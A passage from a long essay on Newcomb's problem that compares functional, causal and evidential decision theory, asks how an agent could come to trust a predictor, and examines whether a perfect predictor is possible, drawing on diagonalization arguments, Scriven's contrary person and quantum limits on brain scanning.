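Demski also argued that CDT has the same problem, since it too takes the causal structure as given and has no account of how the agent learns it. The randomised trials that MacDermott and colleagues describe are at least a partial answer for CDT. Demski further argued that physics is mathematics, so even a CDT agent must imagine mathematical falsehoods. He withdrew this second argument in the comments on MacAskill's critique, after someone pointed out that physical theories already imply what would happen if one changed part of a system.

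Schwarz asks why the agent doesn't suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem". Such agents can exist, so the agent wouldn't have to suppose anything impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares considered a similar idea, in which the agent imagines using a different function. They rejected it because the agent would still have to work out how predictors of its real function would respond. In Newcomb's problem this isn't difficult, because if the agent had been different, the predictor would have examined a different agent and made a different forecast. Their objection is stronger for two identical programs in separate rooms, where changing one wouldn't change the other. Impossible suppositions may therefore be necessary for such programs to cooperate, but an agent can reach FDT's verdict in Newcomb's problem without them.

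Schwarz also gives a case in which FDT's advice seems to depend unreasonably on someone else's past choice. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT, and he would rather live miserably than never have existed. If FDT recommended against having children, his father probably wouldn't have had him, so FDT recommends that he have children. Nobody predicts the man's choice in this case, and his father's choice affects the recommendation only because his father used the same decision function.

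A commenter objected that the case is inconsistent if the correlation is perfect, because the father, the grandfather and so on without end would need the same reason to have children. Schwarz replied that he had assumed only a probable match. The case also depends on the man setting aside his knowledge that he exists, as an FDT agent does when it can see the money in the boxes.

### Which theory would a policy-maker teach?

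Yudkowsky and Soares often argue that FDT agents do better than others. Schwarz objects that this depends on how one measures success, and that they have no neutral measure. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, proposes such a measure. He imagines a policy-maker who can make everyone follow the same decision theory, perhaps through education, and asks which theory would give the population the highest average payoff.

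Sjölander's model of Newcomb's problem has one equation for each variable, stating how its causes determine it. The agent's decision theory is one of the variables, with an arrow to the choice and possibly another to the prediction. The model includes the second arrow if the predictor measures something that the theory influences, such as eye movements, body language or brain activity, but not if the predictor uses only facts such as age, sex and education. He compares the decision-theory variable to the decision rule in the mechanised graphs, and to a similar node that Levinstein and Soares use for the agent's algorithm.

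Let x be the small prize and z the large one. Let Δ be the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing if everyone follows CDT, minus that probability if everyone follows EDT. Sjölander assumes that agents have correct beliefs and that the predictor is accurate enough for EDT agents to one-box. Switching the population from EDT to CDT then gains everyone x but costs them an average of zΔ, because the predictor fills fewer boxes. CDT therefore does better when

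Δ < x/z

and EDT does better when Δ is larger than x/z. With Newcomb's prizes, x/z is 0.001. If the theory completely determines the forecast, Δ is 1 and EDT wins easily. If it has no effect on the forecast, Δ is 0 and CDT wins by $1,000 per person.

Two predictors can have the same record of accuracy but different values of Δ. A predictor that looks only at people's education might be 99% accurate because people with different educations currently choose differently. If the policy-maker got everyone to one-box, the predictor's forecasts wouldn't change, and each person would lose $1,000. If the predictor read brain activity instead, its forecasts could change along with people's choices. This is a reason for the advice to depend on the predictor's method, and it doesn't require supposing anything impossible.

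Sjölander doesn't evaluate FDT, but he assumes that two theories are equally predictable if they recommend the same choice to everyone. Any theory that always recommends one box therefore ties with EDT, and any that always recommends both boxes ties with CDT. A theory that recommended one box exactly when Δ was above x/z would match the better of EDT and CDT in every case. FDT would do this if the dependence it looks for matched the effect of people's theories on the forecast.

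A theory that tells people to choose at random could do better still. Suppose everyone two-boxes with probability p, and the predictor then expects two-boxing with probability q(p). Sjölander shows that the best p can lie where the slope of q equals x/z. In Neal's example of three voting simulations, q(p) is 3p² − 2p³ and x/z is 0.001. The slope reaches that value when p is about 0.00017, which matches Neal's advice to one-box with a probability of about 0.99983.

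A defender of CDT can accept all of this and still two-box. Sjölander's measure gives a theory credit for its effect on the forecast, but by the time an agent chooses, the forecast has already been made. MacAskill similarly distinguishes the best kind of person to be from the best act to perform, and argues that CDT can assess both. Schwarz accepts that an engineer might sometimes do well to build an FDT agent, but says this depends on the environment, since someone could punish agents for using FDT. The post *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) describes the two sides as at an impasse, and proposes treating FDT and related theories as theories of commitment. If FDT is about what to commit to, it makes sense for its advice to depend on the predictor's method, because a commitment to one-box earns the million only if it can influence the forecast.

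## Why should the agent trust the predictor?

So far, we have assumed that the agent knows how accurate the predictor is, and often how it works. Otherwise, the agent would need reason to believe that the predictor is skilled, that it follows the stated rule for filling box B, and that its record applies to this agent now. Any of these can be true without the others. A skilled predictor might keep the million instead of putting it in box B, one that follows the rule might be guessing, and one that is skilled and follows the rule might have practised only on people who think nothing like the agent.

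An EDT agent doesn't have to be confident in any of the three beliefs to one-box. Suppose the predictor is perfect if all three are true, and the contents of box B are unrelated to the agent's choice if any of them is false. One-boxing gains $999,000 in the first case and loses $1,000 in the second, so an EDT agent one-boxes when the probability that all three are true is above 0.001. If it gave each belief a 10% chance and treated them as independent, it would be exactly at the threshold.

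But the beliefs usually aren't independent, because the same person vouches for all of them. In *Newcomb's problem, honesty, evidence, and hidden agendas*, a scientist in a tent has a brain scanner that supposedly predicts how many boxes a visitor will take. A visitor who shows that the scanner is unreliable also has reason to doubt the scientist's claims that the scanner has always been right before and that the million always goes in the box when it should. The scientist could be running a scam or could sincerely believe in a worthless machine.

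### What a run of successes can prove

Suppose the agent starts with a one-in-a-million credence that the predictor is perfect, and otherwise assumes that it tosses a fair coin. The blog post *Solving Newcomb’s problem with (possibly non) expected utility theory* (2016) suggests similar odds against a perfect predictor. A coin-tosser is right only half the time, so by Bayes' rule each correct forecast doubles the odds that the predictor is perfect. After n correct forecasts in a row, those odds are 2ⁿ to 999,999.

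| Correct forecasts in a row | Probability that the predictor is perfect | Accuracy the agent should expect | Gain from one-boxing under EDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.5000005 | −$999 |
| 9 | 0.0005 | 0.50026 | −$488 |
| 10 | 0.0010 | 0.50051 | $23 |
| 15 | 0.032 | 0.516 | about $31,000 |
| 20 | 0.51 | 0.756 | about $511,000 |
| 30 | 0.999 | 0.9995 | about $998,000 |

After ten successes, the agent still thinks the predictor is almost certainly tossing a coin, but EDT already recommends taking one box. After twenty, the agent thinks the predictor is about as likely to be perfect as to be tossing a coin. The 67 successes of Arbital's Omega would raise the odds that it is perfect to more than a hundred trillion to one, but a CDT agent who had watched all 67 could still take both boxes.

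One mistake would prove that the predictor isn't perfect, but it could still be very good. If the agent also considers a predictor that is right 99% of the time, a mistake divides the odds favoring that predictor over the coin-tosser by 50. Six more correct forecasts are enough to restore those odds.

The arithmetic can mislead if the list of hypotheses leaves one out, and this list is very short. It could also include Levi's predictor, which always forecasts two-boxing, and the agent might at first think this predictor a thousand times as likely as a perfect one. If every player so far has taken both boxes, the two hypotheses fit the record equally well, so the ratio of their probabilities never changes. The probability of a perfect predictor then stays below 0.001, and an EDT agent takes both boxes however long the run is. A single player who took one box and found the million would rule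 out Levi's predictor.

The example also assumes that the agent watched the games. Suppose instead that it only heard about them from the predictor, and that a coin-tosser would invent a perfect record one time in a hundred. A coin-tosser then has at least a 1% chance of reporting a perfect record, however long the record is. The report can therefore multiply the odds of a perfect predictor by at most 100, from one in a million to about one in ten thousand. Under EDT, the agent still takes both boxes after hearing about a thousand successes, although watching ten would have been enough for it to take only one box.

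A predictor can also mislead people without inventing any results. If it guesses by tossing a coin, it will be right in about twenty of forty games, and it can truthfully report those twenty successes without mentioning the failures. The agent therefore needs to know how many games there were. Watching the games in person doesn't rule out that the players are accomplices who choose as instructed.

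Even a genuine track record may cover only one kind of person. Suppose the predictor is perfect with philosophy students and no better than chance with anyone else, and the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that it resembles the students in the relevant way. The agent should then expect an accuracy of 0.505, which is low but enough for EDT to recommend taking one box.

### Doubts about the rule

The predictor might also fill the box by the reverse of the stated rule. *Solving Newcomb's problem with (possibly non) expected utility theory* suggests that a being who rewards two-boxers because it believes greed is good is just as likely as Newcomb's. If a perfect predictor might follow either rule, an EDT agent should one-box only when the probability of the stated rule exceeds that of the reverse rule by more than 0.001. The post argues that, because the two beings are equally likely, there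 is no reason to cultivate a disposition to one-box before either has appeared. That seems reasonable, but they are no longer equally likely once a predictor has announced its rule and the agent has watched one-boxers leave with a million.

A swindler can profit by leaving box B empty, because he collects the $1,000 left behind by everyone who takes only that box. Arbital's condition that box A burns up if the agent leaves it removes this motive. Without such a condition, the swindler can make the offer more tempting without spending anything. If he promises a billion dollars instead of a million, an EDT agent will give up its $1,000 as long as it thinks there is more than a one-in-a-million chance that he is a perfect predictor and will pay. Philosophers call this kind of swindle "Pascal's mugging". The agent can resist it if its trust falls at least as fast as the promised prize grows.

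### When a perfect record suggests a trick

Cheating can also favour one-boxing. *Newcomb's Paradox and the Direction of Causation* (Mackie, 1977) considers a predictor that always puts the million in box B but removes it through a hidden trapdoor if the player chooses both boxes. This predictor would have a perfect record without foreseeing anything. A CDT agent that knew about the trapdoor would take one box, because taking both would make the million disappear.

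The agent may suspect a trapdoor without being sure there is one. Under CDT, one-boxing gains $999,000 if there is a trapdoor and loses $1,000 if there isn't, so a CDT agent one-boxes when the probability of a trapdoor is above 0.001. A good record can easily raise it that far. Suppose the agent gives a trapdoor one chance in 10,000 and genuine foresight one in a million, and otherwise assumes the predictor is tossing a coin. A trapdoor and perfect foresight both guarantee an unbroken record, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at 100 to 1 however many successes there are. After four successes, the probability of a trapdoor is about 0.0016, and CDT recommends one box. After twenty, it is about 98%, and the probability of foresight is only about 1%. Phyllis McKay argued along similar lines in 2004 that a causal decision theorist who sees an impressive record should suspect a hidden causal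 link, and so take one box.

An agent that finds a trick more plausible than real foresight will see a long perfect record mainly as evidence of a trick. How it should act then depends on which trick it suspects.

| What explains the perfect record | EDT | CDT |
|---|---|---|
| The predictor foresees choices | one box | both boxes |
| A trapdoor removes the million from two-boxers | one box | one box |
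| A hypnotist fills or empties box B, then makes players choose to match | one box | both boxes |
| Luck | both boxes | both boxes |
| The predictor invented the record, and box B is always empty | both boxes | both boxes |

Mackie also discussed hypnosis and luck. He thought a hypnotised player would have good reason to take both boxes, if the player could break free and do it.

The agent could rule out a trapdoor by having someone watch the box. In Gardner's column, Nozick imagined that box B is transparent on the far side and that someone has been staring into it for a week before the choice. He thought this left the decision problem essentially unchanged, which is right if the agent is already sure nobody will tamper with the box. But if the agent suspects a trapdoor, a witness it trusts can confirm that nothing moved in the earlier games, which makes trickery less likely and foresight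 more likely. A CDT agent may then switch from taking one box to taking both, while an EDT agent has no reason to switch.

### Can Omega be honest?

Writers on LessWrong avoid these worries by stipulating that Omega always tells the truth. In his post *Omega lies*, Stuart Armstrong argues that this is harder than it sounds. If Omega predicts by simulation, it tells the simulated agent that it has already made its decision, which isn't yet true. In counterfactual mugging, where Omega asks for money after a coin has come up tails, Omega has to tell the simulated agent that the coin came up tails even when it came up heads. Both arguments work only because the simulated agent believes what it hears. Armstrong adds that an Omega that doesn't simulate anyone isn't exactly lying, but it is still estimating how the agent would react to a false statement from a source it trusts.

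This last point doesn't seem right for Newcomb's problem. A predictor that works from a questionnaire forecasts what the agent will do on hearing that the boxes are ready, and the boxes will be ready by the time the agent hears this. So the charge of dishonesty applies only if the predictor uses a copy of the agent.

Several people who commented on *Omega lies* offered ways to keep Omega honest:

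- Omega could predict without simulating. Others replied, much as Neal does, that perfect prediction of a complicated choice needs a model that does everything relevant that the agent does.
- Omega's statement to the copy could be about a different coin, one that exists in the simulation and did come up tails there.
- Omega could publish how often it is right about one-boxers and about two-boxers. If both figures are close to 100%, the problem is practically the original one, and nobody has been misled about Omega's accuracy.
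- Omega could say something that is true in both places: "Either I am simulating you to gauge your response, or this is reality".

The idea of a different coin works less well for the boxes. A simulation could include a box that is already full or empty, but Omega claims to have filled the box according to a prediction about whoever is listening. For that claim to be true when the copy hears it, Omega would need to have already predicted the copy's choice, perhaps by running a second copy, which would hear the same claim. Publishing error rates doesn't help either if Omega still runs a copy, because the copy would still hear that the boxes are ready.

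The either-or statement is honest, but it means the agent can no longer be sure that the contents of box B are already fixed. A CDT agent that wants the original to get the money therefore takes one box, as in Neal's calculation. A commenter objected that an agent that cared just as much about simulated money would take both.

One commenter called Armstrong's argument "verbal nitpicking", because none of the problems requires Omega to simulate anyone. Armstrong thought his point made little difference to the arguments, but it matters for CDT. If Omega simulates a conscious copy in the same situation and never says anything false to it, Omega can't tell the original that the boxes are already filled, because it would have to tell the copy the same thing before filling them. Two-boxers who rely on Omega's word that the boxes are filled therefore need an Omega that either doesn't simulate them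 or is willing to deceive their copies.

### Is it fair to question the stipulation?

Many people who discuss these problems consider such doubts irrelevant. They stipulate that Omega is accurate and honest so that the agent can be certain of the rules and the only question left is how it should choose. In their view, someone who takes one box because there might be a trapdoor hasn't answered that question.

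Others think the certainty itself needs explaining. The blog post *against newcomb* (2025) argues that anyone who thinks they are facing Newcomb's problem should change their mind. It starts from the philosopher Terence Horgan's version, in which the agent has "act-independent knowledge" that it will very probably act as predicted, meaning knowledge that doesn't rest on evidence about which act it will perform. Horgan uses this knowledge to argue that an agent may disregard the outcomes in which the prediction fails, which leaves a million for one-boxing and a thousand for two-boxing. He doesn't claim that a rational agent must disregard them, and he concludes that two genuine principles of rationality conflict.

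*against newcomb* argues that nobody could know that their act will match the prediction. To know this, you must either know both the act and the prediction or know of some law that connects their causes. If the law fixes your act whatever you think about the boxes, you have no decision to make. If your act still depends on your thinking, the post claims, you can't know in advance that it will match.

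An agent could know that a predictor's forecast will probably match a choice it hasn't made yet, if it has good evidence that the predictor tracks reasoning like its own. Similarly, someone about to add up a long column of figures doesn't know what total they will get. They can know that it will very probably match the total on a reliable calculator, even though their answer depends on their own reasoning.

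The post argues more convincingly that the agent needs enough information to know that the law applies in the present case. It quotes Bermúdez, who insisted that Newcomb's problem has to be a dilemma for the agent, not only for an observer. The agent must be able to work out both recommendations from its own probabilities. So a writer who tells readers that the predictor is 99% accurate, but gives the agent no reason to believe it, hasn't described Newcomb's problem.

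Richard Jeffrey, a leading defender of evidential decision theory, also came to doubt Newcomb's problem. He had once written that it might be seen as a rock on which Bayesianism must founder. Slezak's *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion* reports that by 2004 Jeffrey no longer regarded it as a genuine decision problem and compared it to Escher's staircase, which seems to climb forever but returns to where it started.

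Dilip Ninan, who favours two-boxing, raised a different worry in 2006. People who imagine standing in front of the boxes may be unable to fully believe that their choice can't affect the money. If they suspect even a chance of about 0.1% that it does, one-boxing is the better choice under CDT. Their attraction to one box may therefore come from a doubt that the problem tells them to set aside, in which case it is no evidence for EDT.

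Doubt can also lead readers to favor taking both boxes for reasons unrelated to CDT. They may not quite believe in the predictor's skill, or they may suspect that the earlier winners were accomplices. The stipulation is a fair way to find out what each theory recommends. But philosophers also use people's intuitions about the case to judge the theories, and those intuitions are weaker evidence if people can't fully accept the stipulation.

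### How could an agent learn that a predictor is reliable?

Arbital's Omega never plays with the same person twice, so each agent has to rely on other people's games. An agent that could play many times would have its own record, and wouldn't have to worry about accomplices or about whether other players resemble it. But repeated play also changes the problem. Mackie pointed out that if the predictor learns from earlier rounds, one-boxing now causes it to predict one-boxing later, so a CDT agent that cares enough about future rounds has a causal reason to take one box. If the agent knows which round is the last, it has no such reason in that round. It then has none in the round before either, since nothing it does there would change how it plays the last one, and the same argument applies to every earlier round.

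Researchers who formalize decision theory disagree about how much learning can explain. Some argue that an agent must start out ignorant, so any problem in which it "knows" that the predictor is accurate must allow for the agent to have learned this. If the agent meets many accurate predictors in succession, it will learn a model in which one-boxing causes the box to be full. It will then one-box, even though the model is wrong about the cause.

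Others reply that an agent may face only one such problem, or may be facing its last. A predictor that has read the agent's source code could be accurate in the first round, before the agent has any experience of that predictor. They suggest that the agent could practise on smaller problems during its thinking time and so discover that being predictable benefits it. Defenders of the learning approach answer that the agent still needs some way to find out that this particular predictor is accurate in the first round.

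*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that plays a small version of Newcomb's problem. A standard Bayesian agent gives each hypothesis a probability and averages over them. An infra-Bayesian agent can also hold a set of hypotheses without giving them probabilities, which lets it represent what economists call Knightian uncertainty, where the agent has no good basis for assigning probabilities. It chooses the policy whose worst result across the set is best.

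In their version, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. The agent one-boxes with some probability p. A predictor with accuracy r reads this policy and forecasts one-boxing with probability p(2r − 1) + (1 − r). The agent's average winnings are therefore

10[p(2r − 1) + (1 − r)] + (1 − p)

which rise with p when r is above 0.55 and fall with p when r is below it. Averaged over 1,000 episodes, the program took one box above that threshold and both boxes below it. But the researchers had given it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so, as they put it, "there is nothing to be learned". The experiment shows that the program can use a known accuracy, and doesn't test whether it could discover one.

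An agent that had to discover the predictor's accuracy could easily get it wrong. Suppose the predictor is 90% accurate, and the agent tosses a coin each round to decide what to take, hoping to learn which choice pays better. The predictor reads the policy but can't foresee the coin, so it forecasts one-boxing half the time whichever way the coin lands. One-boxing then pays $5 on average and two-boxing pays $6, and the agent concludes that the predictor has no skill. To discover the skill, the agent would have to compare policies by one-boxing consistently for a while, which pays $9 on average, and then two-boxing consistently, which pays $2 on average.

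Aryal and colleagues did test learning in another experiment, which had no predictor. The agent repeatedly chose between two levers without knowing which gave a reward 70% of the time and which 30%. In a dangerous world, the 70% lever had a trap that sometimes took away 1,000 points. The Bayesian agents started with a probability that the world was dangerous. The infra-Bayesian agent had no such probability and planned for the worse case, though it used ordinary probabilities to learn which lever gave rewards more often. The researchers measured regret, the gap in expected reward between an agent and someone who knew the true world and followed the best policy for it.

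| Share of worlds that were dangerous | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

These Bayesian agents always chose the lever that currently looked better. A version that explored more did about as badly when its starting belief was wrong. Planning for the worst protected the agent from a wrong starting belief, but in mostly safe worlds its median regret was about a hundred times as high.

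An agent deciding whether to trust a predictor would face a similar trade-off. Suppose an infra-Bayesian agent plays for $1 and $10 and knows only that the predictor's accuracy is between 0.5 and 1. It can guarantee an average of $5.50 by one-boxing half the time. If the predictor might instead be a swindler that pays everyone else correctly to build up a record but leaves this agent's box empty, the most the agent can guarantee is $1, and only by always taking both boxes. The agent can't rule out a swindler by looking at other players' winnings, because an honest predictor would produce exactly the same record. A Bayesian agent that gave the swindler a probability could still decide that the chance of $10 was worth risking $1, but it would need a reason for the probability it chose.

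## Can a perfect predictor exist?

An agent can have good reason to trust a perfect predictor only if such a predictor is possible. Four of Gardner's correspondents thought that assuming one exists leads to a contradiction. A famous proof in computer science, which shows that no predictor can be right about every program, seems to support them.

### A program that does the opposite

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Vladimir_Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, restates the proof in terms of agents and predictors. Applied to the boxes, it has four steps:

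1. Suppose a predictor can read any agent's source code and always answers, correctly, "one box" or "both boxes".
2. Write an agent whose source code contains a copy of the predictor. Before choosing, the agent runs the copy on its own code and learns what the predictor will answer.
3. The agent then does the opposite. If the answer is "one box", it takes both, and if the answer is "both boxes", it takes one.
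4. The predictor is wrong about this agent, which contradicts the first step.

Doing the opposite of the forecast is called the diagonal step. In Turing's problem, the program runs forever if it is forecast to stop, and stops if it is forecast to run forever.

Anyone who saw the predictor's answer would know what the contrary agent was about to do. The predictor fails because it must give an answer that the agent can work out before choosing.

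An agent that wants money has little reason to do the opposite of what the predictor expects. A contrary agent gets $1,001,000 if the predictor expects it to take one box, but nothing if the predictor expects it to take both. A cautious predictor fills box B only after proving that the agent will take one box, so the contrary agent always gets nothing.

### What the proof leaves possible

Newcomb's problem needs a predictor that is right about the agents who play, which is much less than being right about every program. Suppose every agent must choose within a million steps of computation, and gets both boxes by default if it runs out of time. A predictor with a faster computer can run each agent's code for a million steps and see what happens. To learn the forecast, a contrary agent would have to run a copy of the predictor, which takes more than a million steps, so its time would run out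 first. The predictor is right about all these agents because it has more computing power than any of them. (An agent with more computing power than its predictor could learn the forecast, which changes the problem.)

Secrecy also protects a predictor from diagonalization. An agent can compute the prediction and do the opposite only if it has the predictor's program and all the information the predictor used. The agent in Newcomb's problem has neither, and the opaque box keeps it from seeing the prediction.

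A predictor with no deadline could run each agent until it chose, and so be right about every agent that ever makes a choice. If it ran the contrary agent, that agent would run the predictor, which would run the agent again, and so on forever. The predictor would make no mistake, but only because the agent would never choose and the predictor would never answer.

A predictor and an agent can't both finish if each tries to simulate the other completely. Simulating every step of a program takes more steps than running it, so the predictor's calculation would have to be longer than the agent's, and the agent's longer than the predictor's.

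Reasoning about code can avoid this regress. Suppose an agent's program says: "Work out the forecast. If it is 'one box', take one box. If it is 'both boxes', take one box." A predictor that ran the program line by line would get stuck on the first instruction, but one that reads ahead can determine that the agent takes one box either way. If the predictor has a built-in time limit, it can also infer that the agent's copy of it will finish. Reading ahead doesn't help with the contrary agent, whose choice depends on the forecast.

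### Scriven's contrary person

The philosopher Michael Scriven made a similar argument about people in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965). He argued that nobody can rationally predict a person's choice if that person chooses rationally, cares more about defying the prediction than about any difference between the options, and knows all the predictor's information in time to work out what follows from it. If the information implied that the person would do one thing, the person would realise this and do another. So the information implies either a false prediction or none. Keeping the prediction secret doesn't help, because the person can work it out.

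One objection is that a person could not defy a predictor who knew everything about them. Scriven answered with an experiment in which someone guesses aloud whether he will turn his head left or right, and he turns it the other way. An all-knowing predictor would also have to say left or right, so each guess has an even chance of matching what that predictor would have said. After ten rounds, the chance that none of the guesses matched is less than one in 1,000. Since Scriven defied every guess, he has almost certainly defied at least one that the all-knowing predictor would also have made.

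Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), replied that Scriven had tacitly assumed that both the predictor and the person could finish their calculations. The amount each must calculate depends on how much the other does. Suppose each needs to do 10% more calculation than the other. Either could finish with a big enough computer, but no pair of computers would let both finish. If only the predictor finishes, the prediction is right, but a predictor that doesn't finish can only guess.

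Scriven could instead suppose that the person can calculate for as long as necessary. Lewis and Richardson answered that the predictor could then do the same. Either both would finish or both would calculate forever, and Lewis and Richardson denied that endless calculation is possible even in principle.

Scriven wanted to show that there could be a person whom no possible predictor could predict. Lewis and Richardson accepted that for any predictor there could be a person it fails to predict, and the halting proof shows the same about programs. They seem right that Scriven's conclusion doesn't follow from this.

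Newcomb's agent doesn't meet Scriven's conditions, because it doesn't know the predictor's information and it wants money more than it wants to be unpredictable. Even if a CDT agent worked out the forecast, it would take both boxes regardless, so a forecast of "both boxes" would come true. Scriven accepted that a predictor could succeed for as long as its data or skills stayed mysterious. He thought that even God could know what we will do only by hiding that knowledge from us or by taking away our ability to want to defy it.

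### Predictions in a deterministic world

Lewis and Richardson's reply depends on limits to calculation. In *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, Rummens and Cuypers (2009) describe a case in which these limits don't matter. The predictor must write down 0 or 1 at a fixed time and show it to the agent, which then picks the other number, so the prediction is wrong however much computing power the predictor has.

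Such an agent could easily exist in a deterministic world, where the laws and the past fix everything that happens. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael 2019) describes a box that flashes red when someone feeds in the prediction "green", and green when someone feeds in "red". This seems puzzling, because a being that knew the laws and the complete past should be able to predict what the box will do.

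Rummens and Cuypers answer that a being outside the universe could predict it. Suppose the predictor inside the universe writes 0 whenever it can't find a correct answer. The agent then picks 1, and an outside observer can foresee both events. The predictor inside can foresee them too, but if it wrote 1, the agent would pick 0. Scriven was therefore wrong to say that the information implies no correct prediction. It implies one that this predictor can't reveal without making it false. Rummens (2022) adds in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability* that the predictor could still keep the correct answer in its memory. Newcomb's predictor similarly hides its forecast in an opaque box.

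Ismael argues that nothing inside the universe could know enough to predict everything. In Newton's physics, no list of past events guarantees a later one, because something missing from the list might interfere. The predictor would have to know that the list was complete, and it could never learn this by collecting more facts. Relativity adds a further limit, because the predictor can't detect light that hasn't reached it yet. If an agent chooses an hour after the predictor fills the boxes, a flash of light that was half an hour away when the predictor finished will reach the agent before it chooses.

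In *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, Dorst offers a different explanation, based on the view that laws of nature summarize everything that ever happens. If this view is right, the laws depend partly on what the red and green box will do, so nobody who is going to face the box could know all the laws beforehand. *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) rejects the whole line of argument and denies that the paradox bears on whether deterministic systems are predictable.

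Newcomb's predictor has to foresee only one choice, which is easier than predicting everything, and it can put the agent in a quiet room to reduce outside interference. Ismael's argument gives a reason to doubt that any physical predictor could guarantee success, since something might always interfere, but it doesn't rule out a predictor that is right 99.99% of the time.

### Agents that choose at random

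No physical predictor could be perfect if some agents choose by chance. Constructor Theory's *Newcomb's Paradox* describes an automaton that bases its choice on a quantum measurement, and points out that predicting this choice perfectly would violate quantum mechanics. If both results are equally likely, no predictor can be right more than half the time on average. Scriven thought that anyone who could foresee truly random events would have supernatural powers.

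Random choice can also be profitable. Suppose a predictor can tell how likely an agent is to take each option, and fills box B if one-boxing is more likely. An agent that one-boxes with 51% probability always gets the million, and also collects the $1,000 from box A 49% of the time. It averages $1,000,490, which is $490 more than it would get by always one-boxing.

Nozick's rule removes this advantage by having the predictor leave box B empty if it expects the agent to choose at random. The same agent now averages $490, because it gets nothing when it takes one box and $1,000 when it takes both. The predictor now only has to foresee that the agent will randomise, not how the random event will turn out. But some agents will take one box by chance and find it empty, so a predictor that follows this rule can be perfect only for agents that don't randomise.

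The rule makes sense only for agents that randomise on purpose. Chance events in the brain might sometimes change a person's choice. If the rule covered those, the predictor might have to leave box B empty for everyone. If such an event reversed one choice in 10,000, no predictor could be right more than 99.99% of the time on average. This is still far above the 50.05% threshold for an EDT agent that values each dollar equally to take only box B.

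### Limits on scanning a brain

Anyone can copy a computer program exactly, but it isn't clear that anyone could do the same with a brain. Aaronson treats this as an open scientific question in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*. According to the no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics, no process can make a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state. If a person's choices depend on such states, a brain scan might miss or destroy something important. The physicist Niels Bohr suggested in 1932 that examining an animal's organs closely enough to follow single atoms would kill the animal.

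Aaronson can imagine worlds, consistent with all known physics, where these limits make people unpredictable, and others where they don't. He says we don't yet know which kind we live in. It also isn't obvious what a predictor should be allowed to do to the person. If it first replaced every neuron with a microchip that worked the same way, prediction would be easier, but someone would have to decide whether the chips were really equivalent to the neurons.

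Aaronson distinguishes this possible unpredictability from ordinary chance, such as radioactive decay, where physicists can calculate the odds. People's choices might instead involve Knightian uncertainty, where no reliable odds exist. If so, it might be impossible to estimate reliably how accurate a predictor would be for a particular person.

A useful prediction may not need a perfect scan. Dorst notes that small measurement errors grow exponentially in chaotic systems, but he also describes a device that turns on its green light whenever a lever is within a certain range. A predictor could measure the lever's position imprecisely and still predict the light correctly. Someone who made up their mind years ago may be like this device, while someone who decides by counting the letters in a childhood memory may be more like a chaotic system.

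Slezak proposes a predictor that uses existing technology. Electrodes on the scalp can detect a change in brain activity about 400 milliseconds before a person is aware of deciding to act, and Slezak suggests connecting them to a computer that fills box B during this interval. But he gives no evidence that the signal shows which option the person will take. Even if it does, the person may have finished deliberating by then. Rummens and Cuypers say the idea of a prediction becomes "rather meaningless" in a similar case, where the predictor succeeds by waiting until the agent no longer has time to react.

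### Reasoning about an act you know you won't perform

Schlesinger (1977), in *The Unpredictability of Some Human Choices*, said that no evidence could establish the predictor's skill. That seems too strong, because a long run of correct forecasts can establish skill, though it can't prove that the predictor never errs. But suppose an agent is certain, for whatever reason, that the predictor is right, so that r = 1.

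An EDT agent needs the probability of finding the million if it takes one box. The usual formula is the probability that it takes one box and finds the million, divided by the probability that it takes one box. If the agent is certain that it will take both boxes, this is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. An agent can become certain of its choice whatever the predictor's accuracy. But if r is 1, learning the forecast, for example by seeing into box B, is enough to make it certain, whereas if r is 0.99, it normally still has some doubt.

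The agent can avoid this problem by keeping a little uncertainty about its choice. If it gives one-boxing a probability of ε, the probability that it takes one box and finds the million is εr. Dividing by ε gives r, however small ε is. Isaac Levi argued that "deliberation crowds out prediction", meaning that agents can't coherently give probabilities to their own options while they are still deliberating. An EDT agent that accepts this must start with the probabilities of outcomes given each act, because it can't calculate them from the probabilities of the acts.

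A program that chooses by proving statements about its options has a similar problem. In logic, a statement of the form "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false. So if the program takes both boxes, the statement "if I take one box, I get nothing" is true, whatever the predictor would have done. Nesov points out that the program might prove this statement first, along with "if I take both boxes, I get $1,000". It would then take both boxes, which would make the statement about taking one box true.

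His solution is for the program to take the diagonal step against itself. If it proves that it won't take an option, it takes that option. A program whose reasoning never proves anything false will therefore never prove that it won't take one box. This also prevents the misleading proof. Suppose there are two proofs, each at most L steps long, one that taking one box pays a million and the other that it pays nothing. Together they would prove, in a little over 2L steps, that the program doesn't take one box. If the program checks every proof up to that length before choosing, it would find this one and take one box, so its reasoning would have proved something false. A commenter objected that a longer check might change the program enough to increase L too. Nesov agreed, and said that the method needs an upper limit on L.

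### Does a perfect predictor leave the agent a choice?

Some people think that an agent facing a perfect predictor has no decision to make, because the choice was settled before the predictor examined the agent, who is now only carrying it out. One-boxers and two-boxers would both submit a program that takes one box if they knew a predictor would read it first, so their disagreement seems to disappear.

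Compatibilists, who think that people can choose freely even if everything they do has earlier causes, reject this argument. *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem* calls a predictor infallible if it is certain that the prediction is in fact correct. Under this definition, an agent can be certain that its choice will match the prediction and still have both options available, in the sense that it would take either one if it decided to.

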